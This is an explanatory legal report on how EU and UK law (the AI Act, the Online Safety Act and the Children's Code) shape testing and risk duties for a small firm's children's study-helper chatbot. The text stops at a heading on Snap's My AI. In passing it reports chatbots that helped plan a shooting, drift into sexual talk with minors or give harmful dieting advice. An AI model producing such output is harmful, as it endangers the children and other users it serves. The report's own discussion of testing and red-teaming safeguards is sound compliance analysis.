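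The fine-tuning experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether safety has changed. The one-third test only determines whether the ten-person company should document a model it did not train. The company remains the EU provider of its *system* however little it fine-tunes, so it still has to test the system if the system is high-risk.

### Tests that fit the pupils

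Four articles of the Act contain most of what a provider must test and report. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system to find the right measures against those risks and to make sure it performs consistently for its intended purpose. It can run the tests at any time during development, but must run them before launch.

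The provider also has to choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. If the study helper marked short science answers, the company might decide that its marks must fall within one point of an experienced teacher's on 95% of answers. It could not wait for the results and then decide that 88% was enough. A probabilistic threshold suits language models because they may answer the same message differently each time.

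Under Article 9, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The article does not prescribe testing with children. But nearly all the students whose work a secondary school grading tool marks are under 18, so a provider that tested only on university essays could hardly show that the tool performs consistently for its intended purpose.

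The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, they must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must take account of features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. For example, essays by American 17-year-olds would be a weak basis for testing a tool that marks the homework of 12-year-olds in Cork.

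Article 10 is less clear about the training data of a model that the provider bought. Its requirements cover training, validation and testing data if the system uses techniques that involve training a model, and only testing data otherwise. A company that writes a system prompt for somebody else's model has trained nothing, but its system could not work without the developer's training, so either rule could apply. The stricter rule would make the ten-person company responsible for data it has never seen. Its own test set has to suit its pupils under either rule.

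The provider must then give the results to the customer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also state how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and the provider to declare the accuracy figures and the metrics used.

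None of the four articles mentions language, but it affects both a product's intended purpose and its risks to fundamental rights. If the company advertises a product for pupils who write in English, Polish or Urdu, its intended purpose includes all three, and a test set entirely in English would not be representative. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination based on language. A grader that gave lower marks to good answers in awkward English, written by pupils who speak Polish at home, would therefore pose the kind of risk that Article 9 requires the provider to identify.

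This argument is sound, but the provider still has a lot of discretion. The Act sets no minimum number of test items in Urdu, and a provider might decide that separate figures for each language are not "appropriate". A single average could hide a gap as wide as the one Oladimeji and colleagues found between English and Hausa. Technical standards could eventually supply some of the detail, but their delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

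The tests also have to cover changes to the model. In a variant of Schnurr's recruitment case, the vendor replaces the foundation model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the whole system changes. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the provider planned for it in the original assessment. The ten-person company could state in its first assessment that it will move to new versions of the same model, and list the tests each version must pass. Otherwise, each new version may require a new assessment.

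One of Schnurr's hospital cases shows a weakness in judging systems one by one. A hospital uses one system to score the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's score. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the second system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable. The risk to patients has changed, though perhaps neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

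### What the school has to do

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system has to use it carefully but does not have to repeat the provider's tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a school with a high-risk grading tool would have to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would also have to keep logs under its control for at least six months and tell pupils that the tool helps make decisions about them. If the school controls the tool's input, such as scanned exam papers, it must make sure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative.

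The school must also monitor the tool according to its instructions. If the school has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even in normal use, it must stop using the tool and, without undue delay, tell the authority and the provider or distributor. A teacher could trigger this process by noticing that the tool kept marking down pupils from Polish-speaking families, but by then it would already have marked pupils' work.

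Some EU deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 of the Act applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A state school, for example, would have to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do to them, and what the school will do if that harm occurs. The school would then send the result to the authority.

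A school could complete this risk assessment without having the tool mark any essays. Under the article, the school is expected to take account of the information the provider supplied, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. If the company never tested the tool with Polish-speaking pupils, the school's assessment is unlikely to reveal the problem. A good assessment could still serve part of the purpose of a test, because the school knows which languages its pupils speak and can ask the company for results for each one.

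### A study helper that only explains

For education, the list of high-risk uses covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. "Evaluate learning outcomes" could describe almost any tutor, since even a chatbot has to judge whether an answer is right. The European Commission reads the phrase narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. It distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve. Under the draft, only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation fall into this category of high-risk uses.

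The draft and the Commission's web page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, include cases similar to the study helper. The table applies them to features the company might offer.

| Feature of the study helper | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Explains homework and comments on practice answers | No |
| Makes exercises harder or easier as the pupil improves | No |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | No |
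| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Listed use, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Marks tests that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Reports grades after each unit, which the teacher uses for the final grade | Yes |
| Recommends whether a pupil should join a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Watches pupils for cheating during an exam | Yes |

The first version of the study helper falls in the top row. The case for placing it there is stronger when families subscribe at home, because the draft also excludes tools that pupils choose to use for informal learning and that lead to no recognised credential. The company should be careful with later features. The draft excludes systems that adjust the difficulty of course material, but includes systems that a school uses to determine the most suitable course or training module for a pupil to take next. A feature that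 moves a child from one unit to another could fit either description.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. If the ten-person company writes "not for grading" in its contract and "cuts your marking time in half" in its brochure, the brochure is likely to count against it. The draft also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

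If the study helper is outside the list, Articles 9 to 15 do not apply, and no other part of the Act creates a general duty to test a chatbot before launch. The company must design the product so that pupils know they are dealing with an AI, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. It must also take measures to support AI literacy among its staff, a duty that the Digital Omnibus softened. The company could follow both rules without finding out that the helper explains fractions wrongly in Urdu, or that it responds badly to a child who writes about self-harm.

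A company may need data on ethnicity to test whether its AI system treats ethnic groups differently, but European law protects such data strictly. A new Article 4a in the amended Act lets providers of systems that are not high-risk use this data, under tight conditions, to detect and correct harmful bias. The article explicitly states that this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

The Commission says the short list of high-risk uses spares most AI products an unnecessary burden. The listed uses are mostly decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, where a wrong decision can affect someone for years. The list is less suited to children's chatbots, because much of the danger lies in the conversation. A companion chatbot for lonely 13-year-olds can fall outside the high-risk rules, even though they cover a helper that awards one mark towards a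 geography grade. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions.

### Bans that depend on foreseeable outputs

The bans in Article 5 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, and two of them are relevant to children's chatbots. One covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary bad advice would not meet that standard.

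Both bans cover a system that has this effect, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the company tuned the study helper to keep pupils talking, and some of them stayed up half the night with it and stopped seeing their friends. The company could not defend itself just by showing that it meant well. It would therefore have good reason to test long conversations before launch. But neither ban requires testing, and a company that tests nothing breaks neither if it happens to cause no such harm.

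The Act also bans using AI to infer people's emotions in schools or workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. If the company planned a camera feature to detect when a pupil was bored in class, it would have to drop the idea, even if tests showed that the feature was accurate.

The two newest bans come closer to requiring tests. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual or intimate images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Marketing a system for either purpose is illegal. Marketing an ordinary system that can produce such material is also illegal if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and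 adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. These safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. A provider probably could not demonstrate this without trying to defeat its own safeguards.

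These bans hardly affect the study helper as long as it produces only text. They would matter more if the company added an image generator for pupils' projects, because a pupil might upload a photograph of a classmate and ask for a sexual version. Article 5 applies to AI systems, so the ten-person company would be answerable for its own product, even though another firm had trained the image model. That firm's safeguards would count in the company's favour only to the extent that they still worked inside the study helper.

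Testing for child sexual abuse material is legally risky because making the material is a crime. The recitals mention red-teaming as a legitimate activity where national law provides the relevant defence. A small company would need to know whether Irish law provides this defence before testing, and would probably do better to use a developer or specialist with permission to run such tests. For other intimate imagery, it could use pictures of adult staff who had explicitly consented and check whether the filters blocked every request.

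The duty is narrower for EU deployers. The Act prohibits a school from using a system to create such material, but does not penalise it for using a poorly protected image generator for lawful purposes. The provider remains responsible for the safeguards.

### When the study helper starts to grade

If the company adds a feature that marks end-of-term tests, and the marks count towards pupils' final grades, its product becomes a high-risk system under the draft guidelines. Having a teacher approve each mark does not change this, because human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. The draft's example of a high-risk grading tool only proposes grades.

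The Act exempts listed systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. A tool that checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording is exempt, but a tool that marks the answers does the assessment itself, so it would probably not meet any of these conditions. It could not be exempt if it profiled pupils, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

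The same model may therefore sit in two versions of one product with very different duties:

| Organisation | The helper only explains | The helper also grades |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation for companies that build on its model | The same, plus a written agreement on information, access and help |
| Ten-person company | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; observe the bans | Also manage risks, test before launch, use representative data and report accuracy |
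| School in Ireland | Support staff literacy; observe the bans | Also follow instructions, oversee, monitor and report; assess effects on rights if it is a public body or provides a public service |

For grading, the company would assess its own compliance. Among the uses that the Act lists by name, only biometric systems may need an outside body. The company would have to document its tests and be ready to show them to an authority, but no independent party would necessarily repeat them before the first school term. With ten employees, the company is too large to be a microenterprise, which has fewer than ten. However, the Digital Omnibus has extended a simpler form of quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms, without changing their testing duties.

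The company might try the grader on real pupils first. The Act's exclusion for research and development before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which have their own safeguards and usually require informed consent. The company could avoid some of these requirements by starting with old exam papers that teachers have already marked, if it has the right to use them. It could then check whether the grader's marks differ from the teachers' more often for pupils who speak Polish or Urdu at home.

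The duties for listed uses such as grading start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A grading tool lawfully on the market before the December 2027 cut-off can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This grace period applies to the type of system, so one sale before the cut-off covers later copies. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before the cut-off and then change little. That may be hard for a company that builds on another developer's model, because if the developer retired the model, the company would have to switch to another, which could well be a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, which might include those for state schools, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

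Different authorities would then supervise the companies. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has sole responsibility for the rules on general-purpose models and, under the Digital Omnibus, for most systems built on such a model by the same company or corporate group that developed it. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the model developer launched its own grading tool for schools, the AI Office would normally oversee it. An Irish authority would oversee the ten-person company's tool, even though it is built on the same model and sold to the same schools. If both tools marked Polish-speaking pupils too harshly because of a flaw in the model, the Irish authority could act against the ten-person company, but only the AI Office could enforce the model rules against the developer.

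## What does the UK Online Safety Act require of a service that includes a chatbot?

The UK's Online Safety Act does not require the ten-person company to test its model for British pupils, and the first version of the study helper probably falls outside the Act. Unlike the EU AI Act, which regulates a system mainly by its purpose, the UK Act regulates a service by how it works. If users can see one another's content, or if the service searches several websites, the provider must assess the risk of harm and reduce it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, treats test results as useful evidence for that assessment but does not expect every provider to have them. On 8 December 2026 the government proposed extending part of this regime to the chatbots that the Act does not cover.

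### Chatbots inside and outside the Act

A chatbot can come under the Act in three ways, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). It can be, or be part of, a user-to-user service, where people share messages, images or other content. It can be a search service, which searches more than one website or database. Or it can publish pornographic images, video or audio, and the provider must then use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from them.

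Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives examples of chatbot services that the Act covers. A group chat in which several people talk to the same bot is a user-to-user service, as is a site where users build chatbots for others to talk to, such as one on which people had made "virtual clones" of dead children. A chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums is a search service.

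A chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the bot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains that text doesn't count for the pornography rule. A companion chatbot that only writes erotic stories may therefore meet all three conditions.

The study helper's first version appears to meet them too. It produces only text, does not search the web and keeps each pupil's chats separate. It retrieves passages from syllabuses and past exam papers, but this is unlikely to make it a search service if the company keeps them in one database of its own. If it queried the live websites of three exam boards, it probably would be a search service, because Ofcom also regulates specialist search services that draw results from a fixed set of sites. However, the Department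 for Education wants schools to have a log of pupils' messages, and a dashboard where a teacher reads them arguably lets one user encounter another's content.

Even within a user-to-user service, the main duties may not cover the chatbot's own replies, because those duties concern content that users generate, upload or share. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content. If the company let pupils post their conversations to a class page, a reply that encouraged self-harm would become user-generated content once a pupil posted it, but the same reply in a private chat might not be regulated.

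### Can a model developer be the provider?

The *Online Safety Act 2023* places the duties on the service's provider. For user-to-user and search services, it treats the entity in control as the provider, "and that entity alone". The Act therefore does not divide the duties between the developer and the downstream deployer, whereas the EU AI Act gives each of them a share.

A model developer can be a provider when it runs its own public chatbot with web search, but it is much less likely to be the provider of a customer's user-to-user service. If the study helper let pupils share chats, the company would control who could use the service because it would open and close the accounts. The developer could shut the service down by cutting off the company's access to the model, but it would not decide which pupils could join.

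The provider is harder to identify when the chatbot can search the web. The Act defines a search engine's operations as those that enable users to make search requests and those that generate responses to them. If the ten-person company switched on a web-search tool supplied with the developer's model, the developer's servers would run the search and its model would write the answer, but the company would decide when pupils could search and what its filters removed. Both firms would have some claim to be in control. Ofcom has published expectations about how firms should decide which of them is the provider in a similar case, where a search engine licenses its index from a larger rival. The company would be wise to settle the matter in its contract.

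For other kinds of internet service, the Act uses a different test to identify the provider. This test matters for pornography and may matter more if the Act is extended. The provider is whoever controls what the service publishes or displays, and a person who makes a content-generating tool available on the service counts as controlling what the tool generates. This wording seems to fit the company that puts a chatbot in its product better than the developer that trained the model. But where a machine generates the service itself, the provider is whoever controls the machine. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers clearly controls the machine. If the company uses the model through an API, it is uncertain who controls the machine, because the company writes the system prompt but the developer can change the model.

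The Act exempts services that UK education providers supply for education, because many of them already have safeguarding duties to protect children online. A study helper that a company sells to a school is not exempt merely because pupils use it in class. The company decides which schools and families get access, which suggests that it is the provider of the service. It might argue that the school is the provider because the school chooses which pupils can use the helper, but it could not make this argument for children who subscribe at home.

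### What the assessment has to cover

If the company added a class page where pupils share their chats, it would have to assess the risk of illegal content on the service. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026, version of 25 June) groups more than 130 offences into 18 kinds of illegal content, from terrorism and fraud to encouraging suicide. The provider rates each kind as negligible, low, medium or high risk, based on how likely the harm is and how badly it would affect people. It must also consider other kinds of illegal content if it has reason to expect them.

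The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", which Ofcom takes to mean specific to the service and accurate about its risks. The provider must consider who its users are, including their number, ages and languages, and any groups at particular risk. It must also consider uses it did not intend. For the study helper, these would include pupils using it for company.

A service that children are likely to use needs a second assessment, with its own record, of content that is harmful to children. Some of this content is legal, such as material that promotes eating disorders. Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* also requires this assessment to be suitable and sufficient and to take account of the service's users and functions. The Act requires providers to consider each age group of children separately, so the company could not assume that its 11-year-old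 and 15-year-old users face the same risks.

In its guidance, Ofcom treats a provider's low capacity as a possible risk factor, because a firm with few staff and little money may manage risks less well. Ofcom normally expects a provider to rate the risk of grooming as high if adults or other users can message children privately and can tell from profiles or groups that they are children. A class page with private messages could easily meet these conditions, whichever model the company uses.

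The requirement to consider languages goes further than anything the AI Act states expressly, but the company would only have to record that some pupils write in Polish or Urdu and think about how this affects the risks. Under Ofcom's code for user-to-user services, providers of large or riskier services should have regard to the languages of their UK users when they resource their moderation teams. That could mean hiring someone who reads Urdu to deal with reported posts, which would not show whether the model gives worse answers in Urdu.

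### When a new model means a new assessment

A provider that starts a new service, or changes an existing one so that the Act applies to it, has three months to complete its first illegal content assessment. Pupils could therefore use the class page for most of a school term before the company had finished assessing it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, will require testing before launch.

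After that first assessment, the provider must complete a new one before it makes any significant change to the service's design or operation. Ofcom considers a change significant if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. Its examples include adding or removing functions and putting a new machine-learning model into a recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees. A company that added a chatbot to an existing social network would almost certainly need a new assessment.

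The guidance doesn't say whether replacing one language model with another is a significant change. A change to a small service generally has to be larger than a change to a big one to be significant, so the replacement is less likely to qualify for the ten-person company. But Ofcom thinks a change is very likely to be significant if it materially affects a vulnerable group, such as children, or the effectiveness of existing safety measures. A new model could easily do either. The system prompt that reliably stopped the old model from discussing dangerous diets might work less well on the new one, and the company can hardly know without testing it.

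The model's developer may also update it when the provider has not planned any change. The duty to assess a planned change fits this case poorly, though the provider must still keep its assessment up to date. Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months, which is a long interval for a product whose model might change several times a year.

### Can an assessment be "suitable and sufficient" without tests?

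Ofcom expects some providers to consider product testing when they assess risk. It divides evidence into "core" inputs, which every provider should consider, and "enhanced" inputs, which large services and those with several specific risk factors should also consider. The core inputs include complaints, past incidents and data on users' ages and languages. The enhanced inputs include product testing, audits, outside experts and consultation with users. Small providers should also use enhanced evidence if they already have it, or if the core evidence does not let them judge the risk accurately.

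That last condition makes it hard to defend an assessment of a new chatbot that includes no tests. A product that launched last week has no complaints or history of incidents, so most of the core evidence does not exist yet, whereas an established forum has years of reports from its users. Ofcom also asks providers whether they can demonstrate that their existing controls reduce the risk. If the company rates the risk of self-harm content as low because of its system prompt and filters, it needs some reason to believe that they work. The obvious way to find out is to send the chatbot the kinds of message a distressed pupil might write, then read the replies.

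The developer's results could supply part of this evidence. But after findings like those for Llama 3.1, a company that knew half its pupils wrote in Urdu would struggle to show that English-only results were enough. Ofcom's guidance would support a demand for better evidence, but it does not set a minimum number of test messages or require a test in each language.

The company might also have done enough to comply if it adopted every measure that Ofcom's codes of practice recommend for its kind of service. Providers that do so are treated as meeting the relevant safety duties, though they must still complete the risk assessment. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law whose work helped to shape the Act, told a House of Lords committee that the codes concentrate on what the legislation specifically mentions, especially age checks and systems for taking content down (Communications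 and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Taking content down does little for a child who has already read a chatbot's reply, because it works by removing posts that other people could still find.

### Snapchat, Novi and Grok

Ofcom has shown that it will challenge a poor risk assessment. Ofcom (2026) reported on 15 January that it had reviewed 104 assessments in the previous year, totalling more than 10,000 pages, and had told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or further information. Ofcom estimates that the Act may cover more than 100,000 services, so it had reviewed about one assessment for every thousand services.

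Snapchat's risk assessment for illegal content was among the worst. Ofcom thought it did not accurately reflect how likely such content was, and a first revision did not fix the problem. Ofcom then gave Snapchat a final chance to comply before formal enforcement, and the company reassessed every category of harm. Under the new ratings, it must adopt a broad range of safety measures. This case concerned the platform as a whole and was separate from the data regulator's case about Snap's chatbot, My AI. Ofcom's case suggests that a provider cannot safely choose low ratings and wait to see whether anyone objects, but its announcement does not mention any requirement to test a model.

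On the same day, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, had the age checks required of services with pornographic material. The service has nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom could investigate on this ground without examining how the chatbot treats a lonely teenager in an ordinary conversation.

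The investigation into the social network X is more relevant to re-evaluation. Ofcom opened it on 12 January 2026 after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot to create and share intimate images of people without their consent, and alleged child sexual abuse material. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, one question is whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it changed its service. A finding against X could show what Ofcom expects of a provider that adds or alters a generative model. The government mentioned the investigation on 8 December 2026 but did not report a decision.

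Grok was also available as a separate product, over which Ofcom's powers were more limited. In early February Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI, the company that provided the standalone version, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. A person could ask Grok for the same picture in either place, but the Act's duties on user-to-user services applied only on X, where other users could see the result.

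### A new power and a rejected crime

Parliament responded with two Acts that became law at the end of April 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. The regulations can apply to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. The Crime and Policing Act also made it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

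Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, had wanted something stronger. One of her amendments, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or threatening national security or public safety. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot that had not been assessed for this risk, or to fail to deal with a known risk before release. The maximum penalty would have been five years in prison. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the wider set of amendments also covered content harmful to children, including material on suicide and eating disorders, where the user was under 18.

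Under that wording, a firm that trained a conversational model and a firm that built a product on it could both have committed the offence, because the first created the chatbot and the second made it available. Under the existing Act, only the provider of the service is responsible for it.

Kidron argued that the government's power did not define a chatbot, set a time limit or cover legal content that harms children. She cited a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which found that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan a shooting. Ministers replied that they needed to consult before writing detailed rules, and that Parliament could reject any regulations. The Lords approved Kidron's amendments on 18 March, but the Commons rejected the criminal route and the final Act kept the government's power.

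The offence was easiest to justify where it punished a failure to assess, since even a small company can avoid that by doing the assessment. Punishing the output was more questionable because a model's answers to the same message vary, so no amount of testing could assure the ten-person company that its product would never produce the forbidden content. RPC still sees the episode as a reason for firms to stress-test their safeguards.

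### Planned rules for under-18s

The second of the two Acts, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, added section 214A. Ministers can use it to require specified kinds of service to exclude children below a certain age, or to restrict particular functions with time limits or curfews. The government plans to ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027, with the first regulations due before the end of 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) states that the government does not intend to include dedicated educational platforms that support schoolwork. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that one minister has described the target as platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and use an algorithm. A study helper with a small class page should therefore fall outside the ban, though a company that built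 a feed of other pupils' posts around it would risk bringing it within the ban.

The government also plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks for users under 18, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). A company could add a break timer without learning anything about its model. But a model can drift into sexual conversation despite its instructions, especially over a long exchange. To be confident of complying with the ban, the company would need to have someone test the chatbot by posing as a curious 14-year-old who keeps pushing.

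### The consultation of December 2026

The government opened its consultation on section 216A on 8 December 2026. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the consultation asks how to close the gap in the Act, rather than whether to close it, and proposes a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal content and reduce that risk, or face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament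 later that year.

The duty to assess what a service produces would make clear that a chatbot's own replies count. A provider would have to assess its model's behaviour as well as what users post. Past complaints are a poor substitute for testing that behaviour, because the conversations are private and a child may never tell anyone what the chatbot wrote.

The proposal appears to bind the downstream deployer, since The News International describes it as covering "user-facing" generative AI services. A developer that sells model access to other businesses through an API would be covered for its own chatbot, but probably not for its customers' products. The government's announcement refers only to "providers" and does not explain which firm is the provider when one firm's model runs inside another's service. If the regulations keep the existing test for machine-generated services, the two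 firms could still dispute which of them controls the machine. Clear wording would particularly help smaller deployers, which may otherwise have to assess a model without any right to the developer's test results.

For the study helper, the position depends on its features:

| Version of the study helper | Under the Act now | Under the December 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Private text chat, no web search | Probably no duties | Assess and reduce the risk that it produces illegal content, unless exempt |
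| Searches several live websites | Assess illegal content and harm to children in search results | Probably the same, with clearer duties for the model's own output |
| Lets pupils share chats | Assess illegal content and harm to children in what pupils share | Probably the same, with clearer duties for the model's own output |
| Generates images and can produce pornography | Keep children away from it with highly effective age assurance | Also assess and reduce the risk of illegal images |

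A company would need to test its image generator's filters to find out whether the last row applies, because the product's ability to produce pornography depends on how it is configured.

The first row might also change less than it appears. Ministers are considering targeted exemptions, and a small educational tool would be a natural candidate. If the helper were covered, the company would have to consider whether it might illegally encourage a pupil to attempt suicide, but the proposals do not extend to legal content that harms children. A private chatbot's assessment could therefore still leave out lawful advice on extreme dieting, even though the Act already requires a social network used by the same 12-year-old to assess content that promotes eating disorders.

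## What do children's design codes and chatbot laws add?

Data protection law applies even to a private chatbot that falls outside the Online Safety Act, because the chatbot still handles what children type into it. The UK's Children's Code sets out how that law protects under-18s and requires a company to assess the risks to them before launching an online service they are likely to use. The company that offers the chatbot has this duty even if it bought the model from another company, but it can complete the assessment without testing the model. California tried to introduce a similar assessment, but a court blocked it on free-speech grounds. American legislators have since concentrated on specific safeguards for companion chatbots.

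### When children are "likely" to use a service

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, issued its *Age appropriate design code* in 2020. The code has 15 standards, covering matters such as default privacy settings, profiling and parental controls. Failing to meet a standard is not automatically illegal, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law. The most serious breaches can lead to a fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

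The code applies to providers of online services that handle personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children", where "likely" means more probable than not and "children" means anyone under 18. The ICO's *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children* adds that the code applies once more than an insignificant number of children use the service, and gives two invented dating sites as examples. One is popular with young adults and has about 2 million monthly users, of whom more than 50,000 (2.5%) are 15 to 17 years old. Its provider concludes that children probably form a significant group. The other is for people over 50, has about 200,000 users and removes fewer than 20 children a month, so the code does not apply. The ICO warns companies not to treat these figures as benchmarks.

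Terms of service that exclude under-18s make no difference if children use the service anyway. Ofcom found that 81% of children online had recently used a chatbot, so the maker of a general assistant would struggle to argue that all its users are adults. The maker could avoid the code by keeping children out with robust age assurance, but asking users for their date of birth is unlikely to be enough.

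The code does not cover apps that specifically offer online counselling to children, because Parliament excluded "preventive or counselling services". A therapy chatbot for 14-year-olds might therefore fall outside the code, even though it covers a homework chatbot for the same children. General data protection law would still apply to both.

### What the company has to assess

A company covered by the code must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before launch, early enough for the results to influence the design. It must do another before making significant changes to how it uses personal data. In each assessment, the company must consider the children's ages. The code suggests five bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. Companies can use other bands if they can justify them. The study helper's pupils are 11 to 15, so they fall into two of the suggested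 bands, and the code warns that a risk may be high for one band and lower for another.

Parliament has since made part of this law. Since 5 February 2026, providers have had to consider how children's needs differ by age and stage of development, according to *UK data protection*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The ICO's *Using children's information* says that companies already following the code are likely to meet the new duty.

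Besides data leaks, the DPIA has to cover other harms that data processing might cause or contribute to. The code's list includes harmful content, misinformation, compulsive use, poor sleep and loss of autonomy. A chatbot produces each reply by processing the child's message. If a 12-year-old writes that she feels fat and the study helper answers with a crash diet, that reply results from processing her personal data, and the company should have considered the risk.

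The company also has to explain its measures for accuracy and avoiding bias, but the code does not require any particular test. It mentions user testing only as one possible way to consult children and parents, alongside surveys and market research. The ICO expects larger organisations to consult in most cases. It gives smaller ones more latitude, though it thinks some form of user feedback is usually possible. If ten pupils tried the study helper for an afternoon and enjoyed it, the company might still not know how it responds to a message about self-harm.

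The code has no separate requirements for each language either. The argument for considering languages resembles the one under the EU AI Act. A DPIA must address risks to people's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 14 of the Convention prohibits language discrimination in the enjoyment of those rights. But as under the Online Safety Act, a company could discuss its pupils' languages in the assessment without testing the model in them.

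### Why buying the model does not transfer the duty

Data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. When a family subscribes to the study helper, the ten-person company is the controller, because it decides to collect the pupil's messages and send them to the model developer. The developer is normally a processor, but it would become a controller itself if it used the messages for its own purposes, such as training a new model.

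The code's standard on connected toys states that "you cannot absolve yourself of your data protection obligations by outsourcing". A company that buys in the online part of a talking teddy bear keeps those obligations and must also make sure that its suppliers follow the rules. The standard covers physical products, but its reasoning rests on the general definition of a controller, which the ICO also applied in its first major case about a chatbot built on another company's model.

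### Snap's My AI

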